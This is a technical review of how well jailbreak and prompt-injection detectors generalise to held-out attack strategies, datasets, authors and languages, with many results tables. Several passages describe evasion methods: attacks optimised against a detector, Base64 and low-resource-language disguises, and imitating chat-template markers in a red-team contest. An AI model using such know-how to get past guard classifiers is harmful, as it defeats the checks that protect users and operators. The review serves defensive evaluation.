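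A model with L layers gives a list of ranks (r₁, r₂, …, r_L). If the ten nearest references are all harmless, their positions are 1 to 10 and the rank is 5.5. If 20 harmful references are nearer than any harmless one, the rank is at least 25.5. An outlier detector trained on the lists from harmless prompts then scores the new list. The team reasons that a jailbreak contains a harmful request but is built to get a helpful answer, so its activations should resemble those of harmful prompts at some layers and harmless prompts at others.

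The team tested ten attack methods on four language models. Mean AUC ranged from 0.923 to 0.953 across the models, and the lowest of the 40 results was 0.835. Other detectors varied much more. These are results for some of them on Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta.

| Detector | What it uses | Mean AUC | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' | Ranks across all layers | 0.944 | 0.891 | 0.981 |
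| SelfDefend | A second language model's judgement | 0.837 | 0.618 | 0.946 |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 0.632 | 0.065 | 0.967 |
| HSF | A classifier on the last layer | 0.631 | 0.002 | 0.840 |
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a refusal direction | 0.584 | 0.088 | 0.811 |

HSF's AUC of 0.002 on Llama-3 means that it scored almost every attack of that type as less suspicious than almost every harmless prompt. On the other three language models, its AUC for the same attack method was between 0.825 and 0.976, so testing HSF on any of those three would not have revealed the failure on Llama-3. How hard an attack family is to detect evidently depends on the detector and the guarded model as well as on the strategy.

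Possible overlap between the reference prompts and the test payloads doesn't seem to have raised the scores much. The attacks all carry payloads from AdvBench, which also supplied some of the harmful reference prompts, so a plain copy of a test payload could be among the references. The paper, however, describes the reference and test data as coming from different datasets. When Zhang and colleagues varied the source of the references on Llama-2, AdvBench alone gave AUCs of 0.88 to 0.89, and a different set of harmful requests gave 0.82 to 0.93.

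Possible tuning on the held-out attacks is a more serious concern. The team compared settings on three of the ten attacks, and the settings used for the main results did best in several of those comparisons. With 800 references of each kind, the mean AUC was 0.938, compared with 0.838 with 200. Replacing the outlier detector with a simpler method lowered the mean AUC from 0.938 to 0.814. If these comparisons guided the design, the three attacks influenced the detector even though it never trained on them. This concern applies less to the other seven attacks, and the detector did well on those too.

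False alarms are a bigger obstacle to using the detector. It caught 95% of the attacks made by one method on Llama-2, but with a false-positive rate of 5% on ordinary prompts, fifty times the 0.1% that Anthropic's team allowed when setting the thresholds for its exchange classifier. The detector flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but those came from OR-Bench, which also supplied 200 of the harmless references. It could flag more such prompts from a new source.

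### New requests in familiar wrappers

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) reports an "out-of-distribution" test that holds out payloads instead of strategies. The paper divides a prompt into its goal and its framing, which correspond closely to payload and wrapper. Its detector, FrameShield, uses a small network to turn a language model's activations into two lists of numbers, one meant to describe the goal and the other the framing. The network is trained on pairs of prompts that have the same goal but different framings, or the same framing but different goals. FrameShield then uses only the framing list, and flags a prompt if that list is further than a fixed cutoff from those of typical harmless framings.

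For the held-out test, the team divided its prompts by goal category, such as fraud or misinformation. It built the collection of typical harmless framings from some categories and tested on the others. This is the "new payload" cell of the two-way split described earlier, where a detector that relies only on wrappers should lose almost no performance.

The team tested two versions on eight language models. One reads the last layer, and the other reads whichever layer best separated 125 harmless prompts from 125 harmful ones in a preliminary comparison.

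| Version | Mean accuracy, main test | Mean accuracy, held-out goals | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 72.9% | 72.3% | 11 points | 12 points |
| Selected layer | 81.4% | 73.8% | 7 points | 29 points |

The last-layer version behaved on average as the theory predicts, though results for single models moved by as much as 12 points in either direction. The selected-layer version's advantage over the last-layer version shrank from 8.5 points to 1.5. Its largest fall, from 94% to 65%, was on the model where it had scored highest. Choosing a layer because it separates known prompts well is a form of tuning, and some of the advantage probably didn't carry over to new goals.

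Incomplete separation of goal and framing could also explain part of the loss. On Llama-3-8B, the framing accounted for 22% of the variation in the framing list, and the goal accounted for 18%. The list was meant to exclude information about the goal, but it still contained enough that a new goal could change the score.

These figures are only a rough estimate of the gap. The "in-distribution" scores in the paper are the same as its main results on the whole dataset, so the comparison doesn't control for some goal categories being harder than others. That may be why accuracy rose in seven of the sixteen cases. The paper also describes refitting only the anomaly detector for this test, so the network that separates goal from framing may have been trained on the held-out categories.

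Farzam and colleagues say the detector is inherently able to generalise to unseen goals. Their results partly support that claim for the last-layer version. The researchers do not report performance on unseen framings, which a claim about new attack strategies would require.

### Training on the tested attack methods

*DecipherGuard* uses every attack strategy in both training and testing. The team put 1,879 harmful requests into the same ten wrappers to make 18,790 jailbreaks, then split the jailbreaks within each wrapper at random. It fine-tuned Meta's Llama Guard on 940 of them, about 94 per wrapper, and tested on 15,032. For each test jailbreak, the chance that training includes the same request in at least one of the other nine wrappers is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%.

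Before fine-tuning, Llama Guard caught 81.6% of the plain requests but only 57.5% of the jailbreaks. Fine-tuning alone raised recall on the jailbreaks to 92.3%. The finished system caught 94.1% because it also has a component that undoes three disguises before the prompt reaches the guard, and the test includes all three. Recall rose from 2.6% to 98.7% on one of them, a standard text encoding called Base64, and from 32.7% to 76.3% on requests translated into Zulu.

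The harmless test examples were 2,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset without attack wrappers, so they would not reveal whether a classifier had merely memorised the wrappers. The paper's combined score implies a false-positive rate of about 1% on these instructions, but that is weak evidence of how often the classifier would flag harmless text in the same wrappers.

A company that faces these ten methods would still be much better off with the system, and it is encouraging that fewer than a thousand examples could bring so large an improvement. The result belongs in the "recall with the family in training" column of a report. The rise from 57.5% to 94.1% is not a held-out gap, even though the paper notes that Llama Guard's original training data contained no jailbreak attacks. The second classifier had extra training and a decoder as well as examples of the tested methods,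 and training on other jailbreaks might have produced part of the improvement.

### What predicts a large gap

An attack's family is a poor predictor of whether a detector will catch it. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary attacks from one automated method with attacks that the same method had also optimised against the detector under test. Both kinds used payloads from AdvBench, and most taxonomies would put them in one family. These are the results on Llama-2, with false-positive rates of 3% to 9%.

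| Detector | Recall on ordinary attacks | Recall on attacks optimised against it |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' | 95% | 76% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% |
| SaP, which checks one layer against learned limits | 73% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% |

The attacker had full access to the model and the detector, which is more than most real attackers have. But the sharp falls in recall show that an attack can keep its family name and still lose the feature that a detector relies on. With AdvGuard, by contrast, attacks from four differently named programs all had that feature, and recall barely changed.

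I therefore expect a small gap when the held-out attacks share a simple feature with the training attacks and the harmless text lacks it. That feature was probably vocabulary in the study by Hawkins and colleagues and repeated rewording in the AdvGuard study. The gap should be larger when the new strategy removes the feature or when harmless prompts also have it. I infer this from a few studies that used different data and measures, and no experiment has yet varied one factor at a time.

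Before trusting a small gap, a developer can check for accidental features that attacks from one source share. The developer can run the same hold-out with a very simple classifier, such as one based on word frequencies or prompt length. If it does nearly as well as the real classifier, the test doesn't require much understanding of attacks. The developer can also put harmless requests into the held-out wrappers, as Wu and Wei did with their paired prompts, and see whether false positives rise. Holding out whole datasets, as Fomin did, removes many of these shared features.

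The *DecipherGuard* data would suit a more direct experiment because every request appears in every wrapper. A developer could run the matched control on each of the ten methods in turn, then plot the ten held-out gaps against the similarity between the held-out attacks and their nearest training attacks. This would show whether similarity predicts the gap, though ten points would be conclusive only if the relationship were strong.

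## Results when whole datasets or red-team sources are held out

Holding out a whole dataset is a different test from holding out a strategy. The classifier can no longer rely on most of the accidental features that one team's prompts share, but it may still have seen the strategies in training, since some, such as role-play jailbreaks, appear in many public datasets.

### Seventeen datasets, held out in turn

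Fomin ran this test on 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, extraction attacks and harmless text. About 47% of the prompts are malicious. Two of the datasets consist of attempts to extract a password under identical system instructions, so he merged them, leaving 17. For each dataset, he trained a linear probe on the other 16 and tested it on that one. He compared the results with five-fold cross-validation, in which the probe trains on prompts from every dataset it is tested on.

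| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with each dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, the share of attack-harmless pairs that the probe ranks in the wrong order rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. The difference between models also doesn't show up in cross-validation, where all four score above 0.995.

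Six of the datasets come with official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy one dataset at a time. These are the results for Llama:

| Dataset | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with it held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (injections and jailbreaks) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
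| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (injections) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so noise could explain small gaps like Deepset's but not the large ones.

Recall on the datasets that contain only attacks varied even more. With Llama, the held-out probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool outputs, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Recall also depended heavily on the model and on where the probe read the activations. On Qwen-3.5-2B, recall on InjecAgent was zero. When Fomin kept Llama but read the activations at the last token of the whole prompt instead of the last token of the user's message, recall on HarmBench rose from 42.8% to 65.0%, and recall on LLMail, a set of malicious emails, fell from 71.4% to 29.1%. A developer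 therefore can't assume that a gap measured with one probe on one dataset will appear with another probe or dataset.

Fomin also compared the held-out probe with two guard models from Meta, setting its threshold to match each guard's false-positive rate on harmless datasets.

| Classifier | False-positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Extraction attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
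| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
| Held-out probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Held-out probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |

At a 3% false-positive rate, the probe does better than Llama Guard on every type except harmful requests, which are Llama Guard's speciality. At 0.4%, the probe does worse than PromptGuard 2 on three of the four types. The comparison may be unfair to the probe, because Meta could have trained its guards on some of these public datasets.

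A language model prompted to act as a judge needs no training examples, so it can't learn shortcuts from them. But Fomin found that its results depended on the wording of its instructions. Across four versions, recall on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 18.9%.

### Looking for dataset shortcuts

Fomin argues that the gap arises because the probes partly learn to recognise datasets. This could easily happen with Mosscap, where every prompt is an attack and comes after the same system instruction to protect a password. A probe that detects the instruction would classify the whole dataset correctly without using the user's text.

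He first checked whether a prompt's dataset could be identified from its activations. A simple classifier using the same activations as the main probe named the right one of 18 datasets for 89.1% of prompts, compared with about 6% for guessing. The 96.6% accuracy mentioned earlier came from a version that used the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Here the list has 131,072 entries, of which about 47 are nonzero at any one token. Researchers like these features because many of them correspond to something a person can recognise, such as persona role play or garbled characters.

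Being able to identify the dataset doesn't mean that an attack detector does so. Fomin therefore trained an attack detector on the autoencoder's features and measured how much each feature's weight depended on any one dataset. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j after training on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset i, the feature's retention is

rⱼ = the smallest value of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ over all datasets i.

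Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full detector, 1.8 without the Enron emails and 0.4 without Mosscap. If removing any other dataset doesn't lower the weight further, the feature's retention is 0.4 / 2.0 = 0.2. The detector relied on that feature mostly because of Mosscap. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5.

By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 (44%) were on Gemma. The Llama figure would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7, so the exact share means little. Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active about as often on harmless prompts as on attacks. The other six were active considerably more often on attacks, so a developer who checked only for that difference would have mistaken them for real signs of an attack.

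A feature can also have low retention because it detects a kind of attack that only one dataset contains. Mosscap supplies nearly all the extraction attacks in the collection, so a feature that detects attempts to extract a password would lose much of its weight without Mosscap. Six of the 14 shortcuts depended on Mosscap. Retention doesn't distinguish features that detect such attacks from features that reflect quirks of the dataset.

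Fomin then tried seven remedies, most of them standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on where its data came from.

| Remedy | Change in held-out accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Zeroing the 22 shortcut features (on Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Training a network to hide which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless examples | 0.0 |
| Giving small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
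| Giving each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Giving each dataset equal weight | −1.0 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

These are changes in accuracy, so they can't be subtracted from the 8.4-point gap in AUC. Still, the six accuracy gaps listed earlier average 14 points, and no remedy raised accuracy by even one point. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively, and a more careful version of one of them might do better.

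The last remedy gives the best clue to why the others failed. Removing the 16 directions that identify datasets raised recall on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, while removing 16 random directions barely changed accuracy. The dataset directions also carried 9.2% of the attack probe's weight, compared with about 0.4% expected by chance. Information about a prompt's origin apparently overlaps in the activations with information about whether it is an attack, so removing one damages the other.

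### How well the explanation holds up

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, which makes shortcuts unusually useful, so the gap could result from Fomin's choice of data. He addresses this by looking only at datasets that contain both. On five of these, the average gap in accuracy was 12.5 points, ranging from 3.4 to 22.2. This is a good answer because knowing that a prompt comes from Jayavibhav, where half the prompts are attacks, doesn't help a classifier predict its label. The paper also gives an average of 41.1 points when a sixth mixed dataset, BIPIA, is included, but that figure can't be for the main probe. The probe was 63.1% accurate on BIPIA when it was held out, so the gap there was at most 36.9 points and the average over all six was at most about 21.

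A badly placed threshold can also lower accuracy on a new dataset, and this was a serious problem on BIPIA. Jayavibhav has the largest gap in the table, but F1 there was less than one point lower at the default threshold than at the best possible one, so the probe did rank its prompts badly.

Part of the gap could also come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes to calculate the AUC of 0.912. In a follow-up study, *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) reduced this problem by calculating a separate AUC for each held-out dataset, ranking its attacks against one shared pool of harmless prompts. On Llama, AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.98 over nine datasets and averaged 0.90, close to the pooled figure. This method doesn't fully solve the problem, because the harmless prompts were also scored while their own datasets were held out. David and Fomin warn that differences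 in scale remain, and they rely on comparisons between versions of a probe instead of the absolute scores.

In the same study, David and Fomin found that adding a short instruction after the user's message helped more than the seven remedies. The instruction asked the model to classify the message as malicious or benign, and they read the probe at the end of it. Average AUC rose by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on a newer Gemma model and 0.6 on a Qwen model. On Llama, asking for the meaningless labels A and B raised AUC almost as much, but only the meaningful labels improved recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Average recall on held-out datasets at that rate was 31% without the instruction, 50% with the meaningful labels and 22% with A and B.

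Fomin's own results include the strongest evidence against the shortcut explanation. When he removed all 14 shortcut features from the Llama detector, its average AUC on held-out mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. If the detector had depended on those features, and they had misled it on new data, removing them should have helped. He thinks other features carry the same information and take over, which is plausible given that there are 131,072 features in total. Even so, the experiment can't show that shortcuts cause the gap, and he says explicitly that he doesn't claim this.

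*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that probes learn surface patterns. The researchers had GPT-4o turn harmful requests into innocent ones with the same grammar and length. For example, a question about making a weapon became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original requests still flagged between 63% and 92% of the innocent versions. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the innocent versions of two datasets, the probes flagged at most 17% of the paraphrases, so they had evidently responded more to phrasing than to content.

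However, each of these probes was trained on only one harmful dataset and one harmless one, so any difference in style between the two could separate them as well as harm did. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probes caught only 7.5% or 29.0% of HarmBench, which was new to them, depending on the harmful dataset used in training. Fomin's probe, which was trained on 16 datasets, caught 42.8%. Training on more sources therefore seems to help, although the two studies differ in other ways.

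Training on one source can also produce false alarms. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) trained detectors on each of four datasets and tested them on the other three. A standard classifier trained on one of these datasets, TomGibbs, wrongly flagged 47% of harmless prompts on average. The paper's own method reduced this to 33%, but it missed 26% of attacks, compared with 17% for the standard classifier.

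Differences in labelling could also explain part of Fomin's gap. A prompt labelled as an injection in Deepset might count as harmless under Qualifire's rules, and a probe can learn each dataset's rules only by training on it. A probe may therefore lose accuracy on a held-out dataset without necessarily being worse at detecting attacks. Measuring this effect would require relabelling a sample from every dataset under one set of rules, which Fomin did not do.

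The gap is well supported, since it appears on four language models and on datasets where recognising the source isn't enough to infer the label. It is still unknown how much of the gap comes from shortcuts, from labelling and from attacks that really are unfamiliar.

### Datasets are not attack families

When HarmBench is held out, the training data still contains AdvBench, another list of plain harmful requests. Fomin therefore also held out whole categories, again with Llama.

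| Category | Accuracy with one dataset held out | Accuracy with the whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless text | 94.2% | 90.5% |

A shortage of training data can't explain the 26.5-point loss on harmful requests. AdvBench has 520 prompts and HarmBench 400, so holding out both instead of one removed at most 520 more prompts from a collection of 105,000. (Other tables in the paper put the starting accuracy at 67.0% or 69.7%, which would make the loss a few points smaller.) Fomin notes that the two datasets lie close together in the activations. They are siblings in the sense used earlier for strategies, so a developer who holds out only one will overestimate how well the probe handles plain harmful requests.

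Results on jailbreaks barely changed when Fomin held out the two datasets labelled as jailbreaks. This is only limited reassurance, because the training data apparently still included jailbreaks from Qualifire and Jayavibhav, which he classed as mixed datasets.

Holding out a dataset can be at least as hard a test as holding out a category, because the format of the data can matter more than the attack. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 released prompt-injection detectors on three benchmarks, with thresholds that allowed 1% false positives. One of the detectors, PIGuard, gave the same scores as Li and Liu's InjecGuard on every input.

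| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code, while AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate assistants that read the output of tools such as calendars and shop databases. PIGuard's public training data contains 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. Liu's test used only BIPIA attacks that were missing from that data, so a check for repeated attack text would have found no overlap. Including the attacks that were in the training data would have raised PIGuard's recall only from 95.1% to 97.9%. Its recall apparently depended more on training with BIPIA's kind of documents than on having seen the same attacks.

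A second comparison gave a similar result. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing those instructions and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. There is no sign of a large benefit from familiarity, though nine instructions are too few to rule out a small one. Horizon-Labs did best on both simulated assistants, although Liu found none of their attack text in its training data. Its developers had trained it on injections planted in documents and tool responses.

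A detector's rank on BIPIA did not predict its rank on AgentDojo. Across the 15 detectors, the rank correlation was 0.01, where 1 means the same order. False-positive rates were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two simulated assistants. The table doesn't measure held-out gaps, because Liu didn't retrain the detectors and they differ in size and design.

*AgentRedBench* (2026) reports much smaller losses. Its detector reads data that an AI agent receives from connected services such as Slack and a calendar. When four services were held out of training, it caught 99.2% of attacks on them. When one of three attack types was held out, it caught between 82% and 89% of that type. According to the paper, the detector generalized because it learned surface markers that the attack types share. Those markers should also help it catch future attacks that have them, but the same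 project built both the training and the held-out attacks, so these splits don't test attacks from a new source.

A held-out dataset should have different creators and a different method of construction from the training datasets, not just a different name. Fomin warns that his test will understate the gap in real use when datasets share a method of construction.

### When the source is a person

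People who write attacks have habits, and a random split puts each prolific writer's work in both the training and test sets. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) showed how much this can matter by re-examining two leading classifiers of hateful Twitter posts. Both had F1 scores above 0.9 on a widely used dataset of about 15,000 posts, but two users had written 65% of the posts labelled hateful. The paper calculates that a program that only recognised those two accounts would score 0.87.

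| Test | F1, Badjatiya and colleagues' classifier | F1, Agrawal and Awekar's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 0.931 | 0.945 |
| Without test data leaking into training | 0.731 | 0.796 |
| No author on both sides | 0.439 | 0.349 |
| No author on both sides, with a wider range of authors | 0.784 | 0.758 |

The second row shows the results after fixing a different mistake in each method. One method calculated its word features from the test posts as well as the training posts. The other copied hateful posts before splitting the data, so identical copies ended up in both the training and test sets. In the third row, the classifiers caught only 15.4% and 3.5% of hateful posts by new authors.

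Unfamiliar authors explain only part of that last fall. The first two rows show results for telling racist posts from sexist ones, while the last two are only for separating hateful posts from harmless ones. The scores in the third row also imply that about half of its test posts were hateful, compared with a third of the whole dataset. But recall of 3.5% means the classifier missed 96.5% of the hateful posts, which is a failure whatever the mix.

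For the fourth row, Arango and colleagues allowed at most 250 posts per author in each class and added hateful posts by other people from a second dataset. The better test of this change used a third dataset that neither version of the classifiers had trained on. F1 on hateful posts rose from 0.21 to 0.53 for one classifier and from 0.22 to 0.62 for the other, although the new training set was less than half the size of the old one. Developers of jailbreak classifiers could likewise limit how many attacks each red teamer contributes.

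Recognising an author is sometimes appropriate. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) deliberately uses people's earlier posts to help detect hate speech, which makes sense for a platform with returning users. A company that monitors accounts could likewise use a customer's earlier attacks, but the result wouldn't be evidence of how well its classifier works on new attackers.

Red-team data is well suited to a split by author if each attack's author was recorded. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people tried to make an AI email assistant send an unauthorised message. In the first phase, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions, an average of about 1,270 each. Teams often refined one attack many times and then reused it on other levels of the contest, so a random split would put near-copies of most teams' work in both the training and test sets.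 The released data includes anonymous team labels, and the organisers recommend splitting by team and by phase.

Splitting the data by team doesn't separate strategies. The leading teams often used the same trick, imitating the hidden markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's reply, so a classifier could learn it from one team and recognise it in another's attacks. A developer has to hold out both teams and strategies to support any claim about new strategies written by new people, just as with families and payloads. Anthropic has tested its classifiers on red teamers absent from training (see the section on Anthropic).

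### Between human and automated red-teaming

Automated attacks take little effort to produce, so developers would like to train classifiers on them and still catch attacks written by people. The clearest test would be to train one classifier on human attacks and another on automated ones, then test both on new attacks of each kind. No published study seems to have done this with matched data, and the available evidence is indirect.

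Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed 25,323 contest emails that had made the assistant call its email tool. Microsoft's production text classifier caught 60.4% of them, a newer version caught 67.8%, and a language model judge caught 99.4%. The organisers contrast the text classifiers' results with those on AgentDojo, where attacks come from fixed templates and a simple text classifier reduces attack success to 8%. They argue that many human attacks read like ordinary work emails. That explanation is reasonable, but the contestants also knew which defences they faced and could keep trying until something worked. An automated attacker with the same feedback might have found emails that were just as hard to detect.

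Fomin's category test gives a little incidental evidence on whether training on template-based injections helps a probe catch human-written ones. His LLMail dataset comes from the same contest, while BIPIA and InjecAgent, the other two sets of indirect injections, are built from templates. When he held out LLMail alone, the probe caught about 71% of its injections. When he also removed the two template-based datasets from training, recall on LLMail rose by 9.9 points. Training on template-based injections apparently made the probe worse at catching human-written ones. This is one result from one probe at a fixed threshold, and Fomin doesn't report whether false positives on similar emails also rose. Still, it is a reason to check that generated attacks help before adding thousands of them to the training data.

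Automated attacks generated by different models also come from different sources. The detector in *AgentRedBench* was not trained on attacks from either GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini-3-flash, but it caught 85.5% and 90.0% of their attacks, respectively. These results are fairly good, but both models were working within the same benchmark.

Human and automated attack data are also becoming harder to separate. Abdelnabi's team had GPT-5.4 summarise the successful attacks from the contest's second phase into 12 families of technique, then write 500 new attacks from the summary. Ninety of them worked against GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2. Because the ideas in these prompts came from the contestants, a developer who trains on them and tests on the original contest emails would not get a fair measure of transfer from machine-written attacks to human-written ones.

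When Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic included successful automated attacks in their classifiers' training data, those attacks and the harmless queries added to balance them generally made up less than 2% of the samples. With so few, the attacks' effect is hard to see, and we can't tell from the classifiers' results against human red teamers how well training on automated attacks alone would work.

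A matched experiment would be fairly simple. People and a program would each write attacks for the same list of payloads, without seeing the classifier or each other's attacks. The developer would train one classifier on each set, using equal numbers of attacks and the same harmless text, and test both on human and automated attacks with new payloads. If the classifier trained on automated attacks caught 90% of new automated attacks and 50% of human ones, while the other caught 85% of the human ones, the program would be failing to produce some kinds of attacks that people write. If both caught about 50% of the human attacks, those attacks would be hard to detect with either training set, and paying more red teamers for training data would help little.

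## Results when languages are held out

A language hold-out keeps all labelled examples in one or more languages out of training, then tests the classifier on those languages. Most of the labelled attacks that developers have are in English, but anyone with a translation program can send the same attacks in Welsh or Amharic. Most current classifiers start from a language model pretrained on text in many languages, so a classifier trained only on labelled English examples usually works to some extent in other languages.

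### Translated copies of training prompts

Translating existing English data is the cheapest way to build the test, but if the classifier was trained on the English originals, only the language is new. The classifier may catch a French translation because the base model represents it much like the English original. The developer should therefore hold out payloads too, as in the two-way split for families, and report recall separately for known and new payloads in the new language. Testing the new payloads in English as well shows how hard they are to catch in a familiar language.

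*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on an open input classifier trained in 46 languages, describes a good rule for splitting the data. Its program groups each base prompt with its harmless counterpart, altered copies and all translations, and keeps the whole group on one side of the split.

### Translated and native test text

Translation can change what a prompt asks for. If a translator softens a harmful request until it is harmless, the test counts the classifier's correct answer as a miss. Language models used as translators can also produce unusable text or refuse to translate. The HaloGuard team found a Swahili refusal stored in place of a translation, and one provider's Yoruba output often collapsed into repeated words.

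Translations are hardest to check in the languages where translation is least reliable. In a trial with Amharic, the HaloGuard team's automatic checker rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that manual review found accurate, so the team switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) relies on people who knew Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check translations into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The paper acknowledges that these checks can't guarantee a prompt is equally harmful to native speakers.

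Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA used a different check in *CultureGuard*. They translated each prompt back into English, ran an English guard model on the original and the back-translated version, and kept the prompt only if the two labels matched. This is sensible for training data, but in a test set it may remove many borderline prompts, whose labels flip easily, and so make the test easier.

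Translation can also strengthen an attack. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) sent 500 attacks to Qwen3-4B, a small chat model. It gave harmful answers to 14 of them in English, 60 when Google Translate had translated them into Russian, and 214 when a smaller translation model had. Grading errors on garbled text may explain part of the increase. Either way, the developer has to check separately for each language and translator that the attacks work.

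Prompts written by native speakers avoid translation errors and include slang and local subjects. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) covers seven Southeast Asian languages with prompts that native speakers wrote or verified, each paired with an English version. A prompt about local customs may be difficult in any language, so if a classifier misses both versions, the language probably isn't the main problem.

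### Classifiers trained on English alone

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages. They did this with two datasets. The easy one combines harmful requests from AdvBench with ordinary instructions. The hard one is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording. These are some of the AUCs on Qwen2.5-7B:

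| Language | Easy dataset | Hard dataset |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second language model gave similar results. A developer who tested only on the easy dataset would conclude that the probe works in Amharic, but it does little better than guessing on the hard one. The test prompts were also translations of the probe's training prompts, so they contained no new payloads. Scores could well be lower on new ones.

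Bad translation may still explain part of the drop. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how many characters matched the originals. Telugu, Vietnamese and Arabic scored almost the same on this measure, but AUC fell between the two datasets by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.019 in Vietnamese and 0.039 in Arabic. This is reasonable evidence against general translation quality as the cause, but it is weaker when applied to XSTest, because many of that dataset's safe prompts depend on double meanings, such as killing a computer process. A literal translation could turn that into a question about killing and still score high, because translating it back would restore the English word.

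Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, learned a single harmfulness direction from the activations for prompts in ten widely written languages and tested it on 13 others. AUC was above 0.85 in most of the 13. However, harmful prompts in rarely written languages scored lower, so a threshold set on the original ten languages could miss them. Resetting the threshold with one or two harmful and harmless examples in the new language often improved F1.

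Balani and Panda object that the harmless prompts in that study were too obviously harmless to show that the model still recognises harm. The objection is fair, though their own hard dataset may contain mistranslated wordplay. Safe prompts that sound dangerous, written by native speakers of Swahili or Amharic, would help settle the disagreement.

Alanova and colleagues built a detector that stores embeddings of 13,811 English attack prompts from the Jayavibhav dataset and flags any new prompt that is close enough to one of them. It has no training in other languages and depends entirely on a multilingual embedding model. The table gives the recall they report, with thresholds set separately for each language to allow about 1% false positives. Google Translate produced the non-English prompts.

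| Test dataset | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard (injections) | 91.9% | 85.3% | 87.7% | 82.3% |
| Jayavibhav (injections and jailbreaks) | 25.6% | 22.2% | 22.8% | 21.1% |
| JBB-Behaviors (harmful requests) | 23.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 (varied unsafe content) | 3.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 6.4% |

The detector's score drops by 4 to 10 points when SafeGuard is tested in a new language, and by 89 points when the test moves from SafeGuard to Aegis in English. Unfamiliar content therefore lowers this detector's score far more than an unfamiliar language does.

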